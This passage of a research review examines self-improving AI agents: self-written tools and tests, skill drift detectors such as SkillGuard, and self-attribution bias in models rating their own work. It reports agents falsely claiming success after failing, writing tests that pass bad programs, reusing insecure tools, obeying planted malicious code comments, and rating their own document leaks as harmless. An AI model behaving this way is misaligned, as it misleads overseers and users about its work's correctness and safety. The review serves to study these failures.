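An unstated requirement explains Codex's behaviour better. Codex wrote the checks that the standard Seaquest instructions required, which covered what the rules rely on. The instructions did not require a check on whether the mission was succeeding, and Codex did not write one until it was given a paragraph explaining why it would matter. Agents often miss unstated requirements in ordinary software and research tasks too. In *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks with requirements that were missing from the user's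 request but discoverable from the project. In one example, a user asks for a module that retries timed-out payments, but the logs show that customers have usually already been charged when a payment times out. The success rates of eight frontier models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower than with a full specification.

The requirement was less hidden in AppWorld, where the standard instructions already said that the program would run every day on its own, that "nobody checks the digest", and that a failed assumption would raise an alarm. Codex still missed 95% of failures. An added paragraph brought this to zero. It said that the program would be repaired only if an alarm was raised, but it also told the agent to write assumptions that would fail whenever a correct report became impossible, "whatever the reason", which nearly specifies what the checks should cover. Because the experiment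 added both at once, it cannot show whether Codex needed to know why the checks mattered or what they should catch.

It also cannot show whether Codex overlooked the requirement or saw it and left it out. *TestJack* (2026), an audit of coding benchmarks, suggests that agents may recognise an implicit requirement and skip it anyway, because training with test-based rewards gives no credit for behaviour that no test covers. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) saw something similar within a task in *Building to the Test*, a small study of 18 runs in which they asked two coding agents to build a reusable software library. Claude wrote 10 or 11 test files of its own in each of three runs without access to the grading tests, but none in six runs with access, although the written task was the same. Cao and colleagues' improvement loop likewise kept versions based on task score alone. They did not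 try a loop that also scored the checks on how many failures they caught. Such a loop would show whether agents such as Codex write better checks without the extra paragraph if rewarded for doing so.

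## Self-made tools that solve the task and fail on new inputs

Agents that save tools for later often select them by task score too, keeping a tool if the task succeeded. But a tool can solve one task and be wrong for almost every other input. Suppose an agent has to read a file in an unfamiliar format and writes a decoder that assumes every record is eight bytes long. The assumption holds for this file, so the answer is correct. The next file has longer records, and the decoder returns nonsense without raising an error. Checking the first answer could not have revealed the mistake, but a held-out test, which runs the tool on inputs the agent did not see when writing it, probably would have.

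Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) made both measurements in *Beyond Task Completion*, using the benchmark EvolveTool-Bench. Almost all the tools scored zero on the held-out tests, which is extreme enough to raise doubts about the tests as well.

### Eleven tasks with a shared library

In EvolveTool-Bench, an agent works through a session of eleven tasks in a fixed order, and any tool it saves stays available until the session ends. The session starts with three "seed" tasks that the agent can do with tools people supplied. Two "gap" tasks then require something the supplied tools cannot do, which gives the agent a reason to write its own. Two "variant" tasks require a capability that an earlier task also required, and a "compose" task requires several capabilities or tools in a chain. A "regress" task returns to an earlier capability after the tool library has changed, and two "adversarial" tasks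 contain edge cases or malformed inputs.

The main results cover eight sessions, five on converting data in proprietary formats and three on numerical problems such as curve fitting. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy graded only tasks for which a program could check the answer, which left 51 graded answers per pass. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, three times under each of five protocols:

- No-Evolution uses only the supplied tools.
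- One-Shot adds each new function to the library without testing it.
- EvoSkill-style saves written hints instead of code.
- ToolMaker-style diagnoses and rewrites a tool before saving it.
- CREATOR-style first decides whether a tool is needed and then writes it.

The last three are adaptations of published systems, so their results are not a verdict on the originals.

For each capability, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy also prepared five or six ordinary inputs and five or six adversarial ones that the agent never saw. They had not saved the tools' source code in the first runs, so they repeated the experiment, saved the code, and tested all 222 tools from the repeat. The table's last column comes from the repeat, and the other columns come from the first runs.

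| Protocol | Graded tasks solved | Tools created | Correct / incorrect reuses | Tools scoring zero on held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Shot | 35.8% | 114 | 18 / 36 | 119 of 119 |
| No-Evolution | 33.7% | 0 | 9 / 18 | n/a |
| EvoSkill-style | 33.2% | 0 | 9 / 27 | n/a |
| ToolMaker-style | 29.2% | 18 | 9 / 15 | 19 of 19 |
| CREATOR-style | 28.7% | 111 | 12 / 24 | 77 of 84 |

Of the 222 tools, 215 (96.8%) got every held-out input wrong. The two protocols that created no tools did about as well on the tasks as the others, so writing tools did not noticeably help. The experiment was too small to detect differences of less than about 8 to 13 percentage points, so it rules out a large benefit from these tools but not a modest one.

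Self-made tools help in some settings. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that builds tools for judging whether an agent's action is risky. GPT-4o judged 78.2% of 252 test cases correctly with a fixed library of these tools and 62.7% without them. The setup with tools also used about three times as many model calls, including a separate risk analysis, so the tools may not account for the whole improvement.

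The split between correct and incorrect reuse is a limited measure of tool quality. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call a reuse correct if the agent used an existing tool and solved the task, and incorrect if it used one and failed. Reuse of a good tool is therefore labelled incorrect when a mistake elsewhere makes the agent fail the task. The counts also include tools that were supplied to the agent, not just those it made. The No-Evolution agent had only supplied tools, and two thirds of its reuses were incorrect, so the difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of the pattern.

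### What a score of zero can mean

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy attribute the gap to overfitting. A tool may work on the input the agent wrote it for, and the check on the task's answer covers only that input. However, the agents solved only 31 to 34% of graded tasks in the repeated runs, so a good number of the 222 tools probably came from failed tasks, where there may have been no success to explain. The tools also sometimes failed visibly, crashing on about half of the adversarial inputs.

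A tool could also score zero because of an interface mismatch, where its logic is right but the test supplies input or expects output in a different format. To show that the tests were fair, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy wrote reference implementations by hand, and these passed all 16 sets of tests. The exercise also exposed two impossible test items, and repairing them changed no tool's score. The reference implementations show that the tests can be passed, but they don't rule out a mismatch, because whoever writes one can fit it to the tests' format, whereas the agent saw only its task.

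One tool from a separate pilot with the larger model Claude Sonnet shows how a mismatch could arise. The function `compute_crc32`, which calculates a checksum (a number used to check whether data has changed), scored zero for correctness and full marks for robustness. It returns −1 for any input that is not raw bytes, whereas another tool from the same session, which decodes a whole file format, takes encoded text. If the tests were meant for the decoder and supplied encoded text, the checksum function would have returned −1 every time. It would then have failed every correctness test without crashing, even if its arithmetic was perfect.

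All 119 One-Shot tools scored zero, which is also suspicious because a tool with faulty logic should occasionally get an easy input right. Seven CREATOR-style tools scored above zero, and one that validates records passed every test in all three runs, so tools written by an agent could pass, at least when the interface the agent chose happened to suit the tests. Running each tool through the same test code on the input for which the agent wrote it would help separate the two explanations. If a tool that had solved its task still failed there, the interface would be the cause. Until someone does this, 96.8% is best read as an upper bound on the share of these tools whose logic was wrong throughout.

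The sample is also narrow. All 222 tools came from one small model, and the three runs of each session gave largely the same outcomes, so there are far fewer than 222 independent results.

The Sonnet pilot provides a clearer case of a tool that looked good during the session. An agent wrote a decoder for a binary format and its own tests for it. Task completion for the session was 0.95, but the decoder failed all 12 held-out inputs. The session has only six strictly graded tasks, so 0.95 cannot be the plain pass rate of a single run. The decoder had scored only 0.50 on the agent's own tests, which suggests that the agent had some warning and used the tool anyway. Other tools in the pilot scored 0.50 on the held-out tests, so zeros may be less common with a stronger model. The problem is therefore likely to exist beyond Haiku, but one session is weak evidence of how often it occurs.

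### Running without errors as a sign of success

An agent may accept a bad tool it wrote because its clearest feedback is whether the code runs. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran, 2026) reports this in a fictional company set up in Odoo, a business system for orders, stock, purchasing and staff. The agent had a command line and wrote scripts to query and change the company's records. In one task it had to supply two customers with 70 chairs by fixed dates and within their budgets, while keeping a profit margin of at least 25%. Afterwards, a program compared the database with the correct end state.

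On ten easy scenarios, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above 80%. When the scenarios involved more decisions and constraints, both it and an agent using GPT-5 began to fail but almost always reported success. Ivanov and colleagues give no exact rate for these incorrect reports, and stronger models have since appeared, so the study is more useful for its examples than as a measure of how often agents now report success when they have failed.

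In one example, company policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The agent's script treated a vendor as American if its name contained a word such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst". Each vendor's record had a country field, but the script did not use it, and the agent did not run the single query that would have turned up evidence against relying on names. The script ran without an error, and Odoo had no rule to reject foreign vendors.

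Another agent received contrary evidence and misread it. It had to scrap circuit boards with water damage and assumed they must be in a fridge, though nothing in the records suggested this. When its search for a fridge returned nothing, it concluded that somebody had already thrown the boards away and didn't question its assumption. The boards were in the warehouse with the rest.

Ivanov and colleagues blame uneven feedback. A wrong field name or malformed request produces an immediate error, but a policy violation or needlessly expensive order does not. They suggest that training on code makes this worse by teaching models that a program has succeeded if it runs. That seems plausible, but they did not test it in their case study.

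Systems that make lasting changes to an agent based on its experience also rely heavily on this kind of feedback. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 108 methods that coding agents use to update their own memory, tools, code or model weights. Of these, 99 used the results of running code, such as tests and builds, to create or select updates, and only five used human judgments.

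### When the author also writes the tests

Besides checking for error messages, an agent could test its own work, provided that its tests measure the right thing. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that control both a program and its tests. In each of ten rounds, a model revised both a program that plays an Atari game and a file of tests for it. The model could see the results of its own tests but not the final evaluation, in which the program played 30 full episodes under changed conditions, for example with the game sometimes repeating the previous action.

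Seven models each built programs for five games. All 35 programs had a final score of at least 0.70 out of 1 on the agent's own tests, and 27 had at least 0.90. Yet 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5 gave its programs perfect scores in all five games, but its Seaquest program scored zero in the hidden evaluation, while random play averages 68 points. Six of the 15 cases are from Pong, where random play scores barely above the minimum. Falling below random play in Pong therefore means little, though a program that loses every point still doesn't deserve a high score on the agent's tests.

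Some agents never found a useful way to play, and others found one but later overwrote it. In one run of the ball game Breakout, a program written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%.

These agents never saw the hidden scores, so they did not ignore them. Guo and colleagues derive the same limit for revisions that the previous section gave for alarms. If harmful and harmless revisions look much alike in everything the agent can see, no rule based on that evidence can reliably tell them apart. An agent can overcome this limit by writing better tests, but not by thinking harder about the same test results. The agents in this experiment lacked evidence partly because the tests they wrote gave high marks to bad programs.

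Making the tests stricter did not solve the problem, because a stricter test can still measure the wrong thing. When Guo and colleagues allowed agents to strengthen their tests but never to weaken them, final Breakout scores were lower for four of six models. Their remedy, SEAL, adds a hidden audit that compares each revision with the current program and rejects any that scores clearly lower. The agent learns only whether the system accepted its revision. SEAL raised the average Breakout score for all six models (from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash), though results varied widely between runs.

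Guo and colleagues conclude that reliable self-improvement requires an acceptance signal outside the agent's control, but their results support this less firmly than their wording suggests. A smaller comparison gave four models the same number of attempts under each condition. The average score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 when the agent's own tests decided whether to keep a revision, and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The agent's own tests therefore produced about four fifths of the gain seen with the hidden audit, without any outside signal. In the larger comparison, which did not equalise attempts, the agent's own tests beat having no gate for only two of five models. An agent's tests may therefore measure a program's quality poorly and still block some damaging changes.

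*Verify by Doing* (2026) suggests that self-evaluation is also more useful when the evaluator collects new evidence. In its system, one part performs the task, and another inspects the result and learns from its inspections. Average scores on the benchmark AutomationBench fell by a modest 2.7 percentage points when the evaluator had to judge from existing records without making new inspections, and by 1.6 points when it could inspect but could not revise its own instructions.

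### Reusing insecure tools

A tool can also work on ordinary inputs and be dangerous on others. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents create and reuse such tools, using 25 pairs of tasks that each target a different type of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first extracts a tar archive, a file that bundles other files, into a given folder, and may save a tool for doing so. It is then asked to extract another archive, which might contain a path that leads outside the folder and overwrites a system file. A tool that extracts archives without checking their paths would complete the first task but be unsafe to reuse for the second.

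Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent acted safely in the second task and, if not, why. On average across eight models, the agent acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In 34.5% of cases, the tool it had made was vulnerable, with rates from 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48% for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. In another 31% of cases, the tool was secure, but the agent used it without a check that the situation required.

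In their introduction, Shao and colleagues also give a higher figure, saying that agents built on models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 create and reuse potentially vulnerable tools in over 76% of cases. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) repeats this figure. In Shao and colleagues' detailed results, 76% is GPT-4o's rate, the highest of any model, and it includes cases where the agent used a secure tool unsafely. The two Gemini models had rates of 56% and 60%.

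Each model was tested on 25 cases, so one case counts for four percentage points and the best and worst models differ by five cases. The results also lack a comparison with agents that had to write new code for the second task. Language models often write insecure code anyway, so the results don't show how much reuse adds to the risk. Reuse does clearly carry a flaw into situations the tool's author did not have in mind. In a separate example, an agent made a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer data, then applied it to medical records. The tool left in age and postal code, which someone might use to identify a patient. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a similar problem with skills, where an agent completes a task in an unsafe way and saves the procedure because it worked.

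Shao and colleagues suspect that over-trust is one cause, including the agent's overconfidence in its own past experience. A simpler possible explanation is that the agents left out a safeguard nobody had requested, as with the missing progress checks in Cao and colleagues' Seaquest programs. Shao and colleagues promised the agent rewards for creating helpful tools and for solving the task, and asked for reusable, general tools. They told it to verify arguments before calling a tool but did not mention security.

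A second experiment supports this reading, because the agents were just as careless with code that other people had written. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight public software projects and asked six models to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused in only 7.3% of cases. When instructed to assess the project's safety first, it refused in 69.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 68.5%. Some of these refusals may reflect general caution rather than discovery of the hidden code. Still, special trust in their own code cannot explain why the models accepted a stranger's code so readily, or why one added instruction made them refuse so much more often. Shao and colleagues recommend that self-made tools be scanned for security problems before the agent saves them and reviewed again each time it reuses them, but they did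 not test either measure.

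## Saved skills after the environment changes

A skill can pass every test when an agent saves it and be wrong a month later, even though nobody has edited it, because something it relied on has changed. This is drift, and it differs from the problem with the decoder in the previous section, which was wrong from the start. If a service renames the field `customer` to `client`, a skill that still sends `customer` may get an error or create a record with no name. A new version of a package may change a default setting that the skill never states. If a website puts its "Delete" button where "Archive" used to be, a skill that clicks the third button in the row deletes a record instead of archiving it.

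A saved skill's environment often changes. Many agents reach outside tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools. In *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026), the share of remote MCP servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Most of that decline came from servers that returned errors, which are easy to notice. *ProbeID* (2026) describes changes that are harder to notice. It repeated the same calls to tools on 16 servers, and from 22 days onward seven tools gave different answers, although every server still had the same version number. At least one of the seven reports current conditions, so its answers should change, but a monitor that checked only version numbers would have missed all seven changes.

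Skills for websites can break even sooner. The code skills that ASI produces often refer to page elements by ID numbers that the browser software reassigns. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) explains that the page may reload after a skill's first click, and the skill's remaining numbers may then point to other elements or to nothing. Skills that find an element by its role, such as "the search input", hold up better. When *SCAFFOLD* (2026) shuffled the internal attributes of pages, its role-based skills lost at most 2.1 percentage points of task success, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 for two other methods.

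*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) kept 355 web tasks the same but changed the sites, by switching to another version or theme, altering the layout and element attributes, or adding pop-ups that blocked clicks. Learned skills did worse after these changes, and the pop-ups did the most harm. Editing a stored skill is a poor defence against pop-ups, because its steps are still correct and the pop-up appears only while the skill is running.

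### Environment contracts

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, try to find drift before a skill fails. Their system, SkillGuard, reads a skill document and lists its environment contracts. An environment contract is a testable assumption about a service, package, interface, setting, data format or login method that must hold for the skill to work as intended. SkillGuard stores each one as a record

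$$c = (t, r, v, e),$$

where $t$ is the type of assumption, $v$ is the value to check, and $e$ is the passage of the skill that contains it. The remaining entry, $r$, is the role of the value, which is either operational or incidental. A value is operational if the skill relies on it, like the version of a package that the skill installs. It is incidental if the skill merely mentions it, as in a comment or a link to a tutorial.

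SkillGuard extracts the records in two passes. The first uses 15 families of text patterns to find explicit mentions of details such as web addresses, version numbers, environment variables and command-line options. The second uses a language model to add assumptions that patterns cannot easily capture, such as the expected format of a response, and to assign each record a role. A skill typically yields 15 to 40 records.

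SkillGuard's main idea is to discard the incidental records before it checks anything. A monitor that checks every value first will raise an alarm when a tutorial moves to a new address, even though the skill still works.

If a changelog or similar source describes a change, SkillGuard represents it as $d = (t', o, n, s)$, which lists its type, old value, new value and source. SkillGuard reports a violation if the contract is operational, its type is compatible with $t'$, and its value $v$ matches $o$. The match can be exact or partial, for instance when the two values share at least two meaningful words. Without such a description, SkillGuard checks contracts against live public evidence, such as package registries and responses from web addresses. It cannot check a contract if no such evidence exists.

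### A deployment skill with one broken contract

An invented skill shows how this works:

```
Deploy the booking service
(Written on a laptop with Docker 24.)
1. Build the image from python:3.12-slim.
2. Set the variable BOOKING_DB_URL.
3. POST the image name to /v1/releases.
4. Check the release until "status" is "live".
   Then report success.
Background: deployment guide, version 1.
```

SkillGuard might extract the following records:

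| Value | Type | Role | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker 24 | Version | Incidental | None needed |
| `python:3.12-slim` | Base image | Operational | The public registry still offers it |
| `BOOKING_DB_URL` | Setting | Operational | No public source to check |
| `/v1/releases` | Interface address | Operational | The address still responds |
| `status` is `live` | Response format | Operational | The documentation still lists this value |
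| Guide, version 1 | Documentation | Incidental | None needed |

Now the hosting company replaces `/v1/releases` with `/v2/releases` and publishes version 2 of its guide, and Docker 25 comes out. A monitor that tracks every value raises three alarms, two of them needless. SkillGuard raises one, for the interface address. It then gives a language model the skill, the broken contract, the passage in step 3, and the old and new values. The model changes one line:

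```
3. POST the image name to /v2/releases.
```

SkillGuard accepts this kind of repair if the new value appears in the skill and the old one is gone. It does not run the skill. If the new address also requires a login token, a repair that only replaces the address passes this test, but the next deployment fails.

### How much drift SkillGuard finds

Fan and colleagues built DriftBench, a benchmark of 880 pairs, each combining a skill with a possible change. A language model invented the drift in 174 pairs, and another 107 use real changes from package registries and changelogs. The other 599 are controls that should not raise an alarm. People audited 176 of the pairs and corrected details in 14, but never had to change whether a pair counted as drift.

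| Method | Drifts found | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and new text | 30% | 0% |
| Checking every value, without contracts | 30% | 40% |
| Scanning for outdated package versions | 11% | 10% |
| Extracting assumptions in one model pass | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard | 76% | 0% |
| Running the skill (simulated) | 100% | 0% |

The last row assumes an environment in which the skill can run in full, which is often not available.

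SkillGuard's 76% detection rate is based on far fewer drifts than the size of the benchmark suggests. Fan and colleagues' breakdown by type adds up to 42 drifts, of which SkillGuard found 32, with a 95% interval of 62 to 88%. That result is also for the best of five language models, and with the other four it found between 24 and 62%.

The false-alarm result is more solid, with no false alarms in 599 controls. But many of these controls were easy, because nothing had changed in 49 of them and only the formatting had changed in 300. The remaining 250 are a real test of the method, because a value changed without affecting the skill. For those alone, the data are compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 1.5%.

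The contrast with the 40% false-alarm rate for checking every value is harder to interpret. On all 599 controls, that rate would produce about 240 false alarms. Finding 30% of all 281 drifts would produce only 84 correct alarms, so about a quarter of the alarms would be right. Fan and colleagues report that 60% were right, so they probably tested this baseline on a different, smaller set of cases.

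They also ran SkillGuard on 49 real skills without specifying what had changed. They had labeled 22 of the skills in advance as affected by drift and 27 as still valid. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, 12 of them correctly, and missed 10 of the 22 affected skills (45%). Reviewers later decided that the two apparent false alarms were also real drift. That decision is debatable for one of them, which concerned a documentation page that had moved, because Fan and colleagues say that a documentation redirect may be harmless.

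SkillGuard misses some drift because it assigns the wrong role to a mention. In a sample of 200 mentions labelled by hand, it recognised 83.4% of the operational ones, so it would leave about one in six real dependencies unchecked. It misses other drift because its patterns fail to extract the mention. The patterns alone found 78% of the real-world drifts with 15 pattern families, but 45% with 7. Adding patterns caused no false alarms, so further patterns may find more drift without causing any.

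### What an agent needs for a repair

SkillGuard repaired 25 of the 32 drifts it had detected, or 78%, in one round. When Fan and colleagues told the model only that the skill was out of date, it succeeded in 2 of 20 cases. It succeeded in 12 of 20 with a plain description of the change, and in 16 of 20 with three rounds of self-revision. The samples are too small to show that contracts help more than a plain description, so most of the benefit may come from learning what changed.

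SkillGuard repaired 60% of all 42 drifts, counting those it missed as failures. Replacing a web address or version number always worked. It repaired none of the three changes to login methods, probably because they require a new procedure and not just a new value. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, SkillGuard detected 8 of 11 skills affected by drift but repaired only 3.

Real software releases are a harder test, because one release can invalidate many lines at once. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) gave six agents a set of skills for a software project and the official record of every code change in its next release. The agents had to update whatever had become wrong and leave the rest alone. The 105 releases were chosen because they affected the skills, and the median number of outdated lines was 92. Agents were scored by F1, which combines the share of outdated lines that they changed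 with the share of their changes that were to outdated lines. Average scores ranged from 29.9% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better, but these agents, unlike most, knew that a release had happened and had the full record of its changes.

MiniMax-M2.5 reached only about half of the affected files and changed 22.6% of the outdated lines. GPT-5.4 changed 74.6% of the outdated lines, but it also edited so much valid text that it altered nearly three times as many lines as were outdated. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files were affected raised the average score only from 32.8% to 45.0%, so much of the difficulty lay in working out which statements within a file had become false. Over-trust explains these results poorly, because an agent that trusted the old skills too much would have edited too little, and GPT-5.4 edited too much.

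### DRIVE and the local effects of a web skill

Public registries don't record when a button on a web page moves. For web skills, *DRIVE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses evidence from the skill's own runs. Each step of a DRIVE skill has an intended operation and an ordered list of selectors, which are different ways of finding the same page element, such as by its label, its position in the page's code or the text beside it. The system tries the selectors in order and uses the first that works.

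DRIVE counts a run as a failure of the skill if an expected local effect is missing, in any of four ways:

- No selector finds the element.
- The action runs, but the address or state of the page does not change as expected.
- The skill does not return the expected result.
- The final page fails the skill's own check.

The system then makes a small repair. It moves a failed selector down the list or removes it, adds one that worked in a later run, or inserts a step such as closing a pop-up. If a skill keeps failing after several repairs, the system deletes it.

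On WebArena, DRIVE solved 52.8% of the test tasks, while the same agent without skills solved 45.5%. This is weak evidence about drift, because Liu and colleagues did not change the sites on purpose, and the gain comes from the whole system, which also includes written advice on how to reason about tasks. Nobody has measured how many broken skills the four signals catch.

These tests can still miss failures. The invoice routine from the first section would pass all four after the supplier reversed its order list, because every selector finds a button, every click opens the expected kind of page, and a file arrives. The list of selectors can also hide a failure. If the first selector no longer matches and the fourth happens to match the wrong button, the skill clicks that button instead of reporting an error. DRIVE also doesn't count a skill's never being retrieved for a page as a failure,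 so a skill could go unused after a redesign changes a site's addresses, without producing any signal for repair.

DRIVE also learns from whole failed tasks, where the evidence is easier to misread. A language model classifies each failure as bad reasoning or bad handling of the page, and that label determines what kind of new skill the system writes. The model agreed with human judges on 69.1% of 81 failures, but it recognised only 20 of the 34 that came from handling the page. In some of the others, a pop-up had blocked the agent, the agent had tried implausible alternatives, and the model blamed its reasoning. The system then writes the wrong kind of skill, even though it had evidence that the page had changed.

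### Skill-V and disagreement with the outcome

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term "contract", but for the whole skill, whereas a SkillGuard contract is an assumption about the environment. A skill's results can prove the Skill-V contract wrong. Each skill has a purpose, a procedure, a version number and a rubric, which is a set of checkable criteria for when the skill applies and what a correct run looks like. The criteria refer only to the task, actions and observations, so an agent can't pass by planning a step it never takes.

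After each training task, the system computes the weighted share of criteria that the run met. The run passes if this share is at least 0.7 and no mandatory criterion failed. The system then compares this verdict with the environment's own report of success or failure:

| Rubric | Task | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Success | The rubric is right |
| Fail | Failure | The rubric is right |
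| Pass | Failure | The rubric is too lenient |
| Fail | Success | The rubric is too strict |

When a rubric's verdict disagrees with a run's actual outcome, a language model proposes a revision to the rubric. In one household task, the agent had to collect two objects and collected only one, but the rubric passed the run. The revised rubric counted distinct objects. Another rubric failed a successful run because it treated two identical actions in a row as a sign that the agent was stuck. The revision raised the limit to three.

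Before accepting a revised rubric, the system replays it on stored runs. Compared with the old rubric, the new one must not disagree with the outcomes more often, reject a larger share of successful runs, or have a lower balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the agent succeeded in 95.3% of tasks with this test and 75.0% without it. Without the test, the system accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made at least one of these three measures worse. A poor rubric can still pass, as the revised rule about repeated actions did even though it rejected two thirds of the successful runs in its replay.

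ALFWorld's rules stay the same, so these results concern skills that were badly specified, not skills that drift has made wrong. Under drift, the replay test could delay the right revision. Suppose the system has stored ten successful runs from before a change and two failed runs from after it, all using the old procedure. The old rubric passes all twelve and is wrong about two. A revised rubric that requires the new procedure fails all twelve and is wrong about ten, so the system rejects it until enough new runs have replaced the old ones. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that old runs may no longer represent correct behaviour after the rules change, and suggest giving them less weight over time.

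### The same format with a different meaning

Drift is hardest to detect when a call's meaning changes but its format doesn't. Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found an example in GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage code repositories. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a `create_repository` call that gives only a name, but 1.3.0 creates a public repository and 1.4.0 creates a private one. If an operator returns to 1.3.0, a call that an agent wrote for 1.4.0 publishes the code. Kim and Kang studied calls that were waiting for approval, but a saved skill that omits the visibility setting carries the same risk for as long as it stays in the library.

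SkillGuard would probably miss this change because the skill doesn't specify visibility, so there is no value to extract and compare. DRIVE's signals wouldn't flag the change on an equivalent web page either, because the site creates a repository and shows it as expected. Skill-V could detect the change, but only if whoever scores the task checks that the repository is private. In that case, the rubric would pass a task that was scored as a failure, and this mismatch would trigger a revision. If the score depends only on whether a repository exists, the rubric and the score match and the skill stays as it is.

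Comparing the descriptions that servers publish for their tools catches some changes, such as GitHub's, where the description changed along with the default. It misses changes that leave the description the same. Version 0.22.2 of the database server DBHub changed data in a supposedly read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 refused the same call under the same description. Kim and Kang's system analyses a server's source code to predict what a call will do, and lets a new version handle a waiting call only if the effect is acceptable. In a test with six waiting calls, it completed the three that would stay private and blocked the three that would have become public. The system requires access to the source code and a reviewed profile of each server.

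For GitHub, a simpler remedy is to state the setting in the call. Both versions kept the repository private when the call included `private: true`. Writing out the defaults a skill depends on also lets a monitor such as SkillGuard extract them. But this would not help the deployment skill if the hosting company changed the meaning of "live" from "customers can reach the program" to "the program has started". The address, field and value would all stay the same, and the skill would report success too early. To catch that, the skill would have to test the result itself, for example by making a trial booking.

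## Judging one's own work from inside and outside a task

Adding a trial booking to the deployment skill would produce better evidence, but something still has to judge the result. In many agents, the model that did the work also judges it. If producing something makes a model lenient towards it, better evidence will help less than it should.

Leniency in the middle of a task can have causes other than a model's favouritism toward its own work, though. A long history may make the model stick to the account it has already given, or may distract it. Using a different model as the reviewer would remove favouritism, but not distraction if the reviewer had to read the same history. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers have to keep the work fixed and change only whether the model produced it or appears to have produced it.

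### One patch, rated in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, ran this comparison on ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A chat model receives its context as a series of turns, each marked as coming from the user or from the assistant, which is the model itself. The same piece of work can appear in either kind of turn, and they used three formats:

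- In the baseline, a new conversation opens with a user message that contains the work and asks for a rating.
- In the previous-turn format, the work appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action as more correct or less risky in the second or third format than in the baseline.

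Two of the settings involve code. In one, the model writes a patch for a real software issue and rates its correctness from 0 to 10, and the project's tests show whether the patch works. In the other, the researchers planted code comments that looked like notes from the maintainers and contained instructions to do something insecure, such as use an unsafe database query. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comment, then asked for a risk rating from 0 to 10 or whether to approve the patch. Two other settings involve computer use. One has 200 prepared scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails, and the other is an office simulation in which an assistant can forward confidential documents to outsiders.

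To measure how well the correctness ratings separated good patches from bad ones, Khullar and colleagues used the AUROC. If $r^+$ is the rating of a randomly chosen correct patch and $r^-$ that of an incorrect one, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(r^+ > r^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(r^+ = r^-).$$

A value of 1 means every correct patch scored higher than every incorrect one, and 0.5 is chance. For patches by GPT-5, the value was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It fell mostly because ratings rose more for incorrect patches than for correct ones.

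In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work. Approval may still have been uncommon, since a rise from 2% to 10% is also fivefold. In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of some real document leaks at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

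The baseline of 0.99 is surprisingly high. A model that could sort patches this reliably by reading them would have little need for tests, so these patches were probably easier to judge than most of an agent's work. The size of the drop may therefore be different in harder cases. Khullar and colleagues also did not study long tasks with many turns, where agents usually review their own work.

### Why fresh work gets the most lenient ratings

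The bias was strongest when the model had itself generated the work it was rating. When the researchers placed GPT-5's patches in Claude Sonnet 4's earlier turn, as if Claude had written them, Claude's ratings separated good patches from bad just as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.99. Khullar and colleagues conclude that the wording of the self-rating prompts cannot be the cause, because it would have raised the ratings of all patches, whichever model wrote them. They suspect that a model somehow recognises its own answer, and that producing the answer acts as a commitment to it.

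In the code settings, the leniency seems to occur only when the model wrote the patch and the patch appears in its own turn. Misreading an issue could lead a model both to write a wrong patch and to approve it, but this cannot explain the difference between formats, because the same model usually gave the same patch a low rating in the baseline.

Telling a model who wrote the patch had little effect. When the patch was in the user's message and only the stated author changed, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which a label crediting the judge with the work raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points, while actual authorship had no detectable effect. These label effects are about as large in points as those Khullar and colleagues treat as small, although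 the tasks differ. The findings conflict more clearly on whether actual authorship matters.

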